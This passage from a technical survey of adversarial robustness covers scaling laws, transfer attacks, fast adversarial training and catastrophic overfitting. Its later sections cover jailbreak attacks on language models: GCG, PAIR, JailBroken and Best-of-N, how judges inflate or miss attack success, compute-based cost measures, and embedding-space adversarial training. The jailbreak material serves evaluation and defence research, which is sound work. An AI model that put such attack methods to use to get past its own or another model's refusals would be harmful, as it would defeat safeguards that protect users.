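where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments (this β is unrelated to the TRADES weight). The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E remains however large they become. With poorer data, both E and the constant B are larger.

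#### Spending compute efficiently

The formula shows how to divide a given amount of computation between a larger network and more images. With good synthetic data, N and D should grow at about the same rate. With the poorest data, most of the extra computation should go into the network, because more images add little.

By this standard, the 2023 leader with 70.69% was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more images. It reached 71.59%, so the formulas had correctly predicted that a smaller network would do better. This is better evidence for the formulas than their fit to the original experiments. According to the main formula, a network half the best size should need only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss, and it would take less computation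 to run.

#### A ceiling near 90%

The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. The best model took a little over 10²¹ operations. Such a long extrapolation is much less reliable than the advice about network size, although three different formulas gave broadly similar results. It also assumes that the type of network and the training method stay the same.

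To find out what causes the ceiling, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best model. They got about 64% right, and did much better on the unchanged versions. Assuming they would get all the other attacked images right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, meaning that the attack had removed any recognisable sign of the correct class. For example, people no longer saw a horse in one altered picture of a horse. An image counted as valid if at least two of four judges (the three people and GPT-4) named the right class, or if one person did so with high confidence. On 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model.

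These results qualify the earlier estimate that 8/255 is well below the size at which an image changes its class, though it may still hold for most images. To fool a very robust model, an attack has to make the image resemble another class, and on CIFAR-10's tiny pictures, changes within 8/255 are sometimes enough to do that. The model's answer on such an image is still an error under the formal definition, because the label y stays the same, but a user would find it hard to call the answer wrong.

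Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. This figure isn't comparable with other models' scores, because the attack would make different images invalid on a different model. The study also had only three participants, all researchers on the project, and the attacks weren't designed to fool people. It shows that some benchmark images no longer match their labels, but it is too small to establish that the ceiling is 90%. Even with those images removed, the model still misclassifies about a fifth of the rest, so most of its errors are genuine.

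#### An add-on from 2026

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, keeps an adversarially trained network and replaces only its final classification step, which avoids retraining the whole network. The new classifier compares the network's internal description of an image with a typical description of each class and chooses the closest class. It builds the typical descriptions partly from stored averages and partly from the current batch of images, using the original network's predictions. Wang reports gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

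The results need independent confirmation, because the design makes the model hard to attack for reasons other than robustness. A small change to an image can make the class descriptions change abruptly, which leaves the attack without a reliable gradient. Wang acknowledges this and tests the model with examples made on several substitute networks, including the original network without the add-on. This is a sensible precaution, but these examples may miss weaknesses of the combined model, as they did with the JPEG defence in the section on failed attacks.

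### Adversarial examples that transfer to other models

Adversarial training makes a model harder to attack directly, but adversarial examples made on that model work better against other models. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) measured this effect on ImageNet in *Defense That Attacks*, using four small networks and eight larger ones, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They made adversarial examples on the small networks, using 2,000 images and a perturbation limit of 16/255, and tested the larger networks on them. The table gives the larger networks' average accuracy, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

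| Examples made on | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained networks | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary networks | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Examples from adversarially trained networks were more effective, by 35 points against adversarially trained targets but only 6 against ordinary ones. The difference appeared for both convolutional networks and vision transformers, and also when the source and target were of different types.

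Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks rely on similar features, so a change that misleads one also misleads the others. Their limit of 16/255 on the size of a change is four times the usual one for ImageNet, so some changes may have altered what the images show, as in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues. Awad and colleagues also trained all the robust networks with one fast method, which uses each gradient for both the attack and the weight update, so the exact numbers may not carry over to models from standard PGD training.

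Earlier CIFAR-10 results suggest that the effect on robust targets also occurs at ordinary limits. Zhang and colleagues used a limit of 0.031 to attack a network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues. The network classified 84.39% of the images correctly when the adversarial examples came from an ordinary network, but only 66.00% when they came from a TRADES network.

Evaluators who use transferred examples to check for gradient masking should therefore make them on an adversarially trained model. Examples from an ordinary network could make a weak defence look much stronger than it is. For the same reason, publishing a robust model's weights gives outsiders a better substitute for attacking other robust models whose weights are secret.

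## Cutting the cost of adversarial training

Most of the computing time in adversarial training goes into the attack, because it runs on every training image in every epoch. Developers can shorten the attack, reuse its gradients, run it on fewer images or replace it. Some of these changes can destroy the model's robustness, sometimes within one epoch.

### Where the cost comes from

Ordinary training takes one forward and one backward pass per image to update the weights. Each PGD step adds another such pair to compute the gradient for the pixels. With K attack steps, the total is

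forward-backward pairs = training images × epochs × (K + 1).

For 50,000 images, 100 epochs and ten steps, this gives 55 million pairs, compared with 5 million for ordinary training. TRADES takes slightly more because it also needs a forward pass on the clean images.

Running time grows more slowly than this count, because an attack step doesn't update the weights or need their gradients. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, timed PGD training of a small MNIST network. An epoch with K attack steps took about 5.4 + 2.65K seconds, so ten-step training took about six times as long as ordinary training on this network, although the count is 11 times as high.

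Adding attack steps takes almost no extra memory, since the computer can discard each step's intermediate results before starting the next. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, measured the same peak memory use of 1.39 GB for single-step and multi-step training on CIFAR-10. Some faster methods need more memory because they store a perturbation for every training image or process several versions of a batch at once.

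Searching for good settings can cancel the saving from single-step training. A single-step run takes two pairs of forward and backward passes per image and a ten-step run takes 11, so six single-step runs use more computation than one ten-step run. *SORA* argues that a method that needs such a search is not really fast.

### Reusing gradients

The backward pass that updates the weights can also supply the gradient for the pixels at little extra cost. Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses each backward pass for both purposes:

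1. Draw a batch of images and add the current perturbation δ.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass to get the gradients for the weights and the pixels.
3. Change the weights to lower the loss and change δ to raise it, keeping δ within the limit.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the batch has had m rounds, then start the next batch with the latest δ.

With m = 8, each batch takes eight pairs. The developer compensates by training for an eighth as many epochs, so the total is 5 million pairs, the same as for ordinary training.

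The attack is weaker than PGD because each pixel gradient is computed with the weights from before the latest update. In the *SORA* experiments on CIFAR-10, a small network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.23% after free training and 46.15% after ten-step PGD training.

YOPO ("You Only Propagate Once"), also from 2019, saves passes inside the attack. The pixels affect the rest of the network only through the output of the first layer. By the chain rule, the gradient for the pixels is

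Jᵀp,

where J describes how the first layer's output changes with the pixels, and p is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. Computing p takes a full forward and backward pass, but J involves only the first layer. YOPO computes p once, holds it fixed for several attack steps, and then computes it again.

With three steps for each of five values of p, YOPO makes 15 attack steps using five full pairs and some work in the first layer. These five pairs also supply the gradients for the weight update, whereas 15-step PGD training needs 16 pairs. The approximation gets worse as the image moves and the true p changes. The two recent comparisons of fast methods below leave out YOPO, so they don't show whether it is still competitive.

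### Attacking fewer examples

Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attack only a quarter of each batch. They sample these images with probability inversely proportional to the size of each image's margin, so images near a class boundary are chosen most often. The training loss combines the average loss on the attacked quarter with a weighted average loss on the whole clean batch.

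With ten attack steps, the clean batch takes one pair per image and the attacked quarter takes 11, so the average is 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.75 pairs per image, about a third of the usual 11. Measured training time on CIFAR-10 fell by much less, from 255.62 to 198.53 minutes. That is a saving of 22%, or a ratio of 1.29, although Ye and colleagues call it nearly a twofold reduction.

The choice of images seems to matter. Under 40-step PGD, the model had a robust accuracy of 40.25%, compared with 30.23% when a random quarter of the images was attacked and 38.02% when every image was. Choosing images whose gradients agreed with the batch average gave 32.19%.

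These scores are probably too high. The researchers' network trained without attacks still had a robust accuracy of 11.55%, whereas a proper attack at this limit usually reduces such a network's accuracy to 0%. Ye and colleagues list AutoAttack among their tests but report no results from it. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence that attacking a quarter of the images is as good as attacking all of them.

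### Training fewer weights

To save memory with large pretrained models, developers often train only some of the weights. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices.

In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) train only about 5% of the model's original weights and freeze the rest. They choose the weights with the largest average gradients during one initial epoch of adversarial training. On ViT-B, a vision transformer, the top 5% of weights accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient size.

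Setting these weights to zero in an adversarially trained model reduced its robust accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% of the weights reduced it only to 39.48%. Zeroing the selected weights also reduced clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%, so they are important for the model in general, not only for its robustness.

On CIFAR-10, sparse fine-tuning beat LoRA on all three transformers that Wang and colleagues tested. On two of them, sparse fine-tuning's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 3.35 and 3.50 points higher. On ViT-B, it also did better than fine-tuning all the weights.

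The method saves memory but not computation, because the backward pass still calculates the full gradient. ViT-B has about 86 million weights, and storing a 32-bit gradient and momentum value for each takes about 0.7 GB. Storing them for only the 3.1 million selected weights takes about 25 MB. This saving matters little on a modern graphics card, but the same proportional saving would be valuable for a model with billions of weights.

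### Taking a single step

The simplest way to shorten the attack is to take one step instead of ten. This reduces the total in the example from 55 million to 10 million pairs. However, models trained with one-step FGSM often fail against PGD.

In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter showed that single-step training could work if each attack started from a random point. Their method draws noise η uniformly from the permitted range, computes the gradient at x + η, and takes one step:

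x′ = Π( x + η + α · sign(∇L(x + η, y)) ).

With a random start, the attack reaches different points around the image, so it isn't enough for the model to learn to classify one of them correctly.

Random-start training works only some of the time. In the *SORA* experiments on CIFAR-10, it gave a PreActResNet-18, a small residual network, 42.48% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. On the very similar ResNet-18, the average was 14.15% with a standard deviation of 20.01 points, which is what three runs would give if one ended at about 42% and two at 0%. On the larger WideResNet-28, robust accuracy was 0%.

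### Catastrophic overfitting

These failures are examples of catastrophic overfitting, in which a model trained on single-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks. Its accuracy under the single-step attack often rises at the same time, and its clean accuracy may stay high. A developer who monitors only these two measures would think training was going well.

The table shows three collapsed models from the *SORA* experiments and one trained with ten-step PGD. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

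| Training attack | Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.21% | 85.99% | 0.06% |
| FGSM with random start | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 84.12% | 92.10% | 0.06% |
| FGSM | TinyImageNet, PreActResNet-18 | 36.61% | 88.21% | 0.01% |
| Ten-step PGD | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 79.17% | 54.62% | 50.99% |

The collapsed models classify attacked images more accurately than clean ones. This is probably because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the direction of its change, which gives the model information about the label that it can use.

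#### Why a single step stops working

FGSM finds the worst change only if the loss is close to linear within the perturbation limit. Suppose instead that the loss along the attack's direction is

L(t) = 0.5 + 2t − 2t²,

where t = 0 is the clean image and t = 1 is the full single step. The slope at the clean image is 2, so a linear approximation predicts a loss of 2.5 after the full step. The actual loss there is 0.5, the same as on the clean image, but halfway along it is 1.0. In a two-class model, any loss above 0.69 means a wrong answer. The model is therefore right at both ends and wrong in the middle, where PGD's shorter steps can find the error.

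Training on the full step can't correct this, because it leaves out the points between the original input and the end of the step. Further updates can even make the problem worse by lowering the loss at the end of the step but not at the points before it. Single-step training rarely recovers once this has happened.

Tests at different limits show the same pattern in real networks. *SORA* trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM attacks at 8/255. The network's accuracy under FGSM was 38.17% at a limit of 3/255 but 91.33% at 5/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the limit, so FGSM's single step must have jumped over many adversarial examples. PGD reduced accuracy to 0.19% at 3/255.

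Larger limits make the collapse more likely because the loss has to stay close to linear over a longer distance. MultiGrad, which uses only the parts of the gradient on which several random starts agree, reached 36.65% robust accuracy under PGD when trained at 12/255, but 0% at 16/255.

#### Detecting the collapse

The small PGD test that developers use to choose a checkpoint also detects most collapses. Two hundred held-out images are enough to detect a collapse, because a fall in accuracy from 45% to nearly 0% is obvious even in a small sample. After a collapse, developers can resume training from the last robust checkpoint with a stronger attack.

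PGD can miss failures. Pan and Yao ran ELLE, a method that penalises nonlinear loss, three times on CIFAR-10. Accuracy averaged 50.74% under ten-step PGD (standard deviation 3.46 points) and 32.46% under AutoAttack (standard deviation 25.27 points). These figures imply that one of the three models scored above 45% under PGD but probably below 10% under AutoAttack. A developer who relied on PGD would have accepted that model, so finished models still need testing with AutoAttack.

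*SORA* introduces PertAlign, a warning sign that takes less computation. It measures the angle between two pixel gradients, the one used for the attack and the one at the resulting adversarial example. Training already computes the first, and the backward pass for the weights can supply the second with almost no extra computation. In a CIFAR-10 run, PertAlign began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

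#### Preventing it

GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced in 2020, trains the model to keep its loss close to linear. It adds the penalty

λ · [1 − cos(∇L(x, y), ∇L(x + η, y))],

where η is random noise within the limit and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the gradients at the two points have the same direction, the penalty is zero. If they point in opposite directions, as at the two ends of the curve above, it reaches its maximum of 2λ. To train on this penalty, the computer has to differentiate a gradient, which uses up much of the time that the single step saves.

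Later methods try to get a similar effect with less computation. N-FGSM draws noise from a range twice as wide as the limit and doesn't clip the result to the limit, so the adversarial examples vary more in their distance from the original image. ZeroGrad ignores the smallest entries in the gradient. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from information saved from earlier ones, and LIET removes label information during training. AAER penalises "abnormal" adversarial examples, which have a lower loss than the original image.

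### Comparing the fast methods

Published results for these methods are hard to compare because researchers used different networks, training schedules and data. Pan and Yao therefore reimplemented more than 20 methods in one codebase and trained them all for 100 epochs without extra data. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a PreActResNet-18 for TinyImageNet.

They ran each method with three random seeds. For each run, they kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images, then tested it with several attacks, including AutoAttack. The table shows the average robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the training time and the peak memory.

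| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Time | Memory | TinyImageNet accuracy | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 117 min | 1.39 GB | 19.77% | 476 min | 4.56 GB |
| PGD without weight averaging | 44.33% | 116 min | 1.30 GB | 17.04% | 476 min | 4.47 GB |
| Free training | 44.34% | 33 min | 1.40 GB | 13.51% | 138 min | 4.57 GB |
| FGSM | 37.28% | 33 min | 1.39 GB | 14.87% | 135 min | 4.56 GB |
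| FGSM with random start | 43.09% | 32 min | 1.39 GB | 16.33% | 135 min | 4.56 GB |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 32 min | 1.39 GB | 18.79% | 136 min | 4.56 GB |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 94 min | 2.01 GB | 17.87% | 599 min | 6.76 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 44 min | 2.54 GB | 19.55% | 187 min | 18.57 GB |
| LIET | 49.99% | 43 min | 1.40 GB | 19.88% | 191 min | 4.61 GB |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 49 min | 1.90 GB | 10.20% | 255 min | 6.58 GB |

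Good single-step methods come close to PGD training. Pan and Yao conclude that they can match or surpass it, but the comparison depends on weight averaging, which uses a running average of the weights from training as the final model. All the single-step methods used it. When PGD training used it too, no single-step method was better on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and LIET's 0.11-point lead on TinyImageNet was well within the variation between runs.

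Weight averaging raised the robust accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 by six points and added only about 1% to the training time, so developers should use it before considering a more complicated method.

LIET took about 40% as long as PGD training and lost at most half a point. GradAlign saved only a fifth of PGD's training time on CIFAR-10 and took longer than PGD on TinyImageNet. Pan and Yao also helped develop LIET, so an independent comparison would be useful.

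NuAT, which penalises changes in the model's output near each image, had the best single-step result on CIFAR-10 but the worst result of all on TinyImageNet. Success on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't reliably predict success on other data. Plain FGSM scored above 0%, probably because the checkpoint selected using the held-out PGD test came from before the collapse.

Pan and Yao do not give the perturbation limit or the number of PGD steps, so their scores are hard to compare with those from other papers. Their networks are also all small.

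### Adapting the step size

SORA, published in June 2026, adjusts the length of the single step as the model changes. It takes a long step when the loss is nearly linear and a shorter one when the gradient changes sharply between the start and end of the step.

The formula comes from treating the loss as a parabola. Let g be the gradient before the step, p its sign, α the step size and g′ the gradient after the step. The loss is highest at a step size of

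α* = α / (1 − p·g′ / ‖g‖₁).

In the example above, α = 1 and the gradient changes from 2 to −2, so α* = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, which is where the loss peaks.

SORA uses g′ from earlier batches to set the step for the next one, which avoids the extra passes needed to calculate the best step for each batch and then attack the batch again. It therefore needs only two pairs per image, the same as FGSM. It replaces the α in the numerator with a constant of 0.02 and caps the result at twice the perturbation limit. It then draws a random step between zero and α* for each pixel value.

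SORA did about as well as N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, and the two differed more on harder datasets. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 8/255. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and PathMNIST contains small images of tissue samples.

| Dataset | Network | SORA | N-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | 43.83% | 43.95% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28 | 23.77% | 23.74% |
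| TinyImageNet | WideResNet-28 | 14.31% | 16.58% |
| ImageNet-100 | PreActResNet-18 | 18.56% | 15.52% |
| PathMNIST | PreActResNet-18 | 35.54% | 1.90% |

*SORA* claims its method is the only fast one to match or beat the best results in every setting. The TinyImageNet result contradicts this, although SORA's clean accuracy there was six points higher than N-FGSM's. On CIFAR-10, SORA is faster but less robust than ten-step PGD training of the same network, which reached 46.15%.

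The PathMNIST result is impressive, but it depends on the settings. SORA's defaults gave 45.56% under ten-step PGD, while other settings the researchers tried gave between 19.90% and 46.85%. The smaller lead on ImageNet-100 is better evidence for the defaults, because the researchers did no tuning on that dataset.

N-FGSM could also do better on PathMNIST with other settings. Halving its step size raised its accuracy under PGD from 18.84% to 37.08% on PathMNIST, but lowered it from 48.73% to 39.84% on CIFAR-10. A developer who uses N-FGSM on unfamiliar data may therefore need several trial runs.

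### Replacing the attack with a penalty

In August 2026, Johnson and Rim proposed a method that needs no pixel gradients during training. It estimates how strongly the network's ReLU neurons could amplify a small change to the image. At each layer, it takes the difference between the values after and before the ReLU, then passes this difference through the remaining layers without their ReLUs to get a possible change to the class scores. The training loss penalises the model if adding a randomly scaled version of this change would move its prediction away from the current answer.

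An epoch took 12.7 seconds, compared with 110.5 for 40-step PGD training, which is 8.7 times faster. By the timing formula, though, three-step PGD training takes only 13.4 seconds, so it is the fairer comparison. Johnson and Rim tested all the models with AutoAttack at ℓ2 limits set as a fraction of each image's ℓ2 length:

| Limit | Ordinary training | Penalty | Three-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
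| 1% | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| 2% | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 7.5% | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| 15% | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

The penalty matches PGD training only at limits where the ordinary model is already almost as robust. At larger limits it clearly helps, but three-step PGD helps more in nearly the same computing time. Johnson and Rim chose their model from 25 random initialisations, but their timing covers only one. They tested the penalty on MNIST using a network with four trainable layers, and it takes more computing time as layers are added. The method improves robustness without pixel gradients, but it doesn't yet offer a practical saving in computing time over training with a short PGD attack.

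### Choosing a method for a compute budget

The table gives the number of forward-backward pairs for 50,000 images and 100 epochs. For free training, it assumes that the developer divides the number of epochs by the number of repeats.

| Method | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5 million |
| Free training | 5 million |
| Single-step training | 10 million |
| Two-step PGD | 15 million |
| Ten-step PGD on a quarter of the images | About 19 million |
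| Ten-step PGD on all images | 55 million |

Multi-step PGD with weight averaging is still the safest choice if there is enough compute for a full run. It gives the best or nearly the best robust accuracy in both comparisons and needs little tuning. Stopping early, the usual remedy for robust overfitting, also saves time.

LIET is a good option for familiar image data if about 40% of that time is available. N-FGSM is simpler and takes less than a third of the time, but loses one to three points in the benchmark. Both need the small PGD test during training, because other single-step methods that worked on one dataset collapsed on another.

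For unfamiliar data or a large perturbation limit, two-step PGD is worth trying before a long search for single-step settings. In the *SORA* experiments on CIFAR-10, two-step PGD scored between 42.24% and 42.72% under AutoAttack on four networks, without a collapse. Those scores are one to three points below N-FGSM's, but clean accuracy was about five points higher. SORA is a reasonable alternative if the model stays robust under PGD in a short trial run.

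If memory is the main limit, the developer should avoid methods that store a perturbation for every image. One such method, FGSM-PGI, needed four times as much memory as PGD on TinyImageNet. Smaller batches reduce memory use with any method, and sparse or low-rank fine-tuning suits very large pretrained models.

The developer also needs compute for the final test. For a model with 50% robust accuracy, running AutoAttack on 10,000 images takes about two and a half times as many model passes as the single-step training run, so the developer may have to test on a random subset of the images.

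## Repeated attacks on language models

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. An evasion attack on such a model is a search for a prompt that makes it comply. An evaluator can run the test-set loop over a list of harmful requests instead of images. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the attack gets a harmful response.

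Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change one slightly, the way they can shift a pixel by 2/255. The attack can therefore use the gradient only to pick candidate replacements, and it has to run the model on each one to see whether it helps.

Researchers also have no agreed way to measure how small a change to a text is. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that researchers have mostly done without one because language models can fail on any prompt. A large enough change to an image also changes the correct answer, but a model that gives instructions for building explosives has failed whatever the prompt was, so any prompt that elicits them counts as an attack. Without a perturbation limit, only the number of attempts and the compute for each one restrict the attacker.

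Checking an image attack takes one forward pass, but to check a text attack, the model has to generate a whole response, often hundreds of tokens long, one token at a time. A person or a second model, called a judge, then decides whether the response is harmful.

### How a judge's errors add up

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound only if every reported success is real. A judge that sometimes flags harmless responses breaks this condition.

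Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 100 harmful requests. The attack gets a harmful response to ten of them at the first attempt, and the model refuses the other 90 every time. The judge flags every harmful response, but also 1% of the refusals. The attack stops at the first flagged response, and the evaluator counts that request as broken. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one of n refusals is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

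| Attempts per request | False alarms among the 90 | Measured success rate | Share of successes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 10.9% | 92% |
| 10 | 8.6 | 18.6% | 54% |
| 100 | 57.1 | 67.1% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 90.0 | 100.0% | 10% |

The true success rate is 10% in every row. A real judge's errors probably cluster on certain requests, which would slow the inflation. Reading the flagged responses afterwards removes the false alarms but leaves the test incomplete, because the attack stopped early on those requests and a later attempt might have succeeded.

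*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports errors of this kind in real evaluations. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models and used one judge to flag responses that looked harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of the flagged responses and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful, according to the paper's counts, although the percentages printed beside those counts are swapped. One attack, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 slightly varied attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful.

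The researchers also tested four other judges on an equal mix of harmful and harmless responses from this set. The judges did little better than chance, and combining their verdicts didn't solve the problem because they often made the same mistakes. This result applies only to difficult cases, because one judge had already labelled every response in the set as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge should recognise.

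Judges also miss harmful responses. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured recall, the share of harmful responses that a judge flags. A classifier trained for the task had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835. Three general chat models used as judges had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94, but recalls between 0.06 and 0.65. For a set of single responses,

measured rate = true rate × recall / precision.

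If 40% of the responses are harmful, the classifier's figures give a measured rate of 47%. A judge with a precision of 0.9 would report 29% at the highest of those recalls and 3% at the lowest. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects only for precision, which removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful responses that the judge missed.

The number of attempts allowed matters just as much. If a model has a 1% chance of complying with a request at each attempt, an attacker succeeds on 1% of such requests after one attempt and on 63% after 100. A perfectly robust model would get the same measured success rates if the judge wrongly flagged 1% of its refusals. A reader who sees only "63%" can't tell whether the model is weak, the attacker made many attempts or the judge was wrong.

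Two attack success rates are comparable only if they come from the same requests, the same number of attempts, and judges with known error rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on comparisons that fail conditions like these.

### Counting compute instead of attempts

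One attempt can take fifty times as much compute as another. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, therefore measure the cost of an attack in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. They estimate the cost of a forward pass as

2 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

and that of a backward pass as about twice as much. They add up the operations of the target model, the judge and any model that helps the attacker, and average the total over all requests, including those on which the attack never succeeds. Plotting the success rate against this average gives a curve, from which they read the compute needed to break half the requests.

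They compared three attacks, each with up to ten attempts per request:

- **JailBroken** uses fixed templates, so each attempt takes only a response and a verdict.
- **PAIR** also runs a second language model that revises the prompt.
- **GCG** searches for tokens with the help of gradients. Each step takes one backward pass and 128 forward passes to test candidates.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, generating a 250-token response takes about 4 trillion floating-point operations, while one GCG step on a 100-token prompt takes about 210 trillion.

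The researchers ran the attacks on ten open models with at most about 8 billion parameters. They used 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and repeated each test with ten random seeds. The table shows seven of the models. Each cell gives the success rate after ten attempts, then the TFLOPs per request needed to reach a 50% success rate. The three Tulu 3 models come from successive stages of training one model: imitation of good answers (SFT), training on preferences between answers (DPO), and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers (RLVR).

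| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT | 31%, not reached | 42%, not reached | 50%, 52.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 52%, 521.2 | 75%, 79.9 | 67%, 40.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, RLVR | 54%, 503.6 | 79%, 72.4 | 90%, 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99%, 20.0 | 99%, 15.5 | 99%, 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73%, 399.7 | 97%, 38.9 | 94%, 22.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36%, not reached | 98%, 31.3 | 86%, 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, SafeRL | 67%, 189.0 | 75%, 44.8 | 83%, 24.5 |

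Attacks can rank differently when they are compared at equal compute instead of an equal number of attempts. After ten attempts on the DPO model, PAIR has a higher success rate than JailBroken, but JailBroken needs about half as much compute to succeed on half the requests. The same reversal occurs on Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. An evaluator with a fixed compute budget could therefore learn more from many attempts that each use little compute than from a few that use more.

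Measuring compute also changes the comparison between model sizes. JailBroken's success rate is almost the same against the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, but reaching 50% success takes 2.8 times as much compute against the largest. With GCG, it takes 20 times as much. Most of that increase comes from the larger model's size, since it has about 15 times as many parameters and so needs about 15 times as much compute for each pass. GCG's lower success rate against the larger model shows that the model does resist it better, but a 20-fold increase in compute doesn't mean a 20-fold gain in robustness.

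Measuring compute adds less information when ranking models. Both measures show that the Tulu 3 model becomes easier to break with JailBroken after SFT, and that SafeRL, a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training, is more vulnerable to GCG than the original. Under PAIR, however, the original is more robust when attacks use little compute and SafeRL is more robust when they use more, which a single success rate would not show. An average over all requests can also hide differences between types of request. Under JailBroken, reaching a 50% success rate on SafeRL took about five times as much compute for requests about harassment as for those about cybercrime.

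The compute figures are approximate. By the researchers' formula, an 8-billion-parameter judge that reads 2,000 tokens, the typical length they give, needs 32 TFLOPs for one verdict. Several totals in the table are smaller than that, so they can't include all of the judge's compute. Ten steps is a very short run for GCG, and *MixAT* (2025) uses 500 in its tests. GCG's low success rates show how little it achieves in a short run, but they are almost no evidence of what an attacker could do with more steps. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks adapted to each defence, which could succeed more often.

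### Why training on text attacks is so expensive

Adversarial training needs a new attack for every training example, and a full attack on text takes too much compute for that. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, estimate that one GCG attack takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. Training on 50,000 such attacks at 200,000 evaluations each would take 10 billion evaluations. PGD training on CIFAR-10 involves far more attacks, but each takes only seven or ten steps on a much smaller network.

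R2D2, an earlier method by Mazeika and colleagues, made training on text attacks feasible by shortening GCG to five steps and reusing its results between training updates. Computing one attack still took 2,565 forward and five backward passes.

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Xhonneux and colleagues changed these embeddings instead of searching over tokens. Because the numbers can vary continuously, a PGD-style attack can follow the gradient again, with a perturbation limit on each token's embedding. They set this limit at 5 to 10% of the average size of an embedding and took ten steps, each needing one forward and one backward pass. The changed embeddings usually don't match any real token, so an attacker who can only type text couldn't enter them.

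The first method, CAT, applies the min-max idea to harmful requests. The attack makes a particular harmful answer more likely, and the weight update makes that answer less likely and a refusal more likely. CAT also trains on ordinary conversations, because otherwise the model might learn to refuse everything. The second method, CAPO, doesn't need these conversations. It adjusts the relative probability of the refusal and the harmful answer by a limited amount relative to the original model.

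R2D2 took about 166 million passes for the whole training run, 299 times as many as CAPO, which took about 553,000. The reduction for CAT is smaller. The paper lists 234,000 passes for CAT, but 780 batches of 64 attacks with 20 passes each already add up to nearly a million.

### Do the gains carry over to text?

In tests by Xhonneux and colleagues, training on embedding attacks also made models more robust to text attacks. Fine-tuning one model with CAPO but without the attacks did not make it more robust, which is good evidence that the attacks caused the improvement. After CAPO training, a version of Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, withstood every attack they tried, but PAIR still often succeeded against two of the models trained with CAT.

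They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation that high would produce with four data points.

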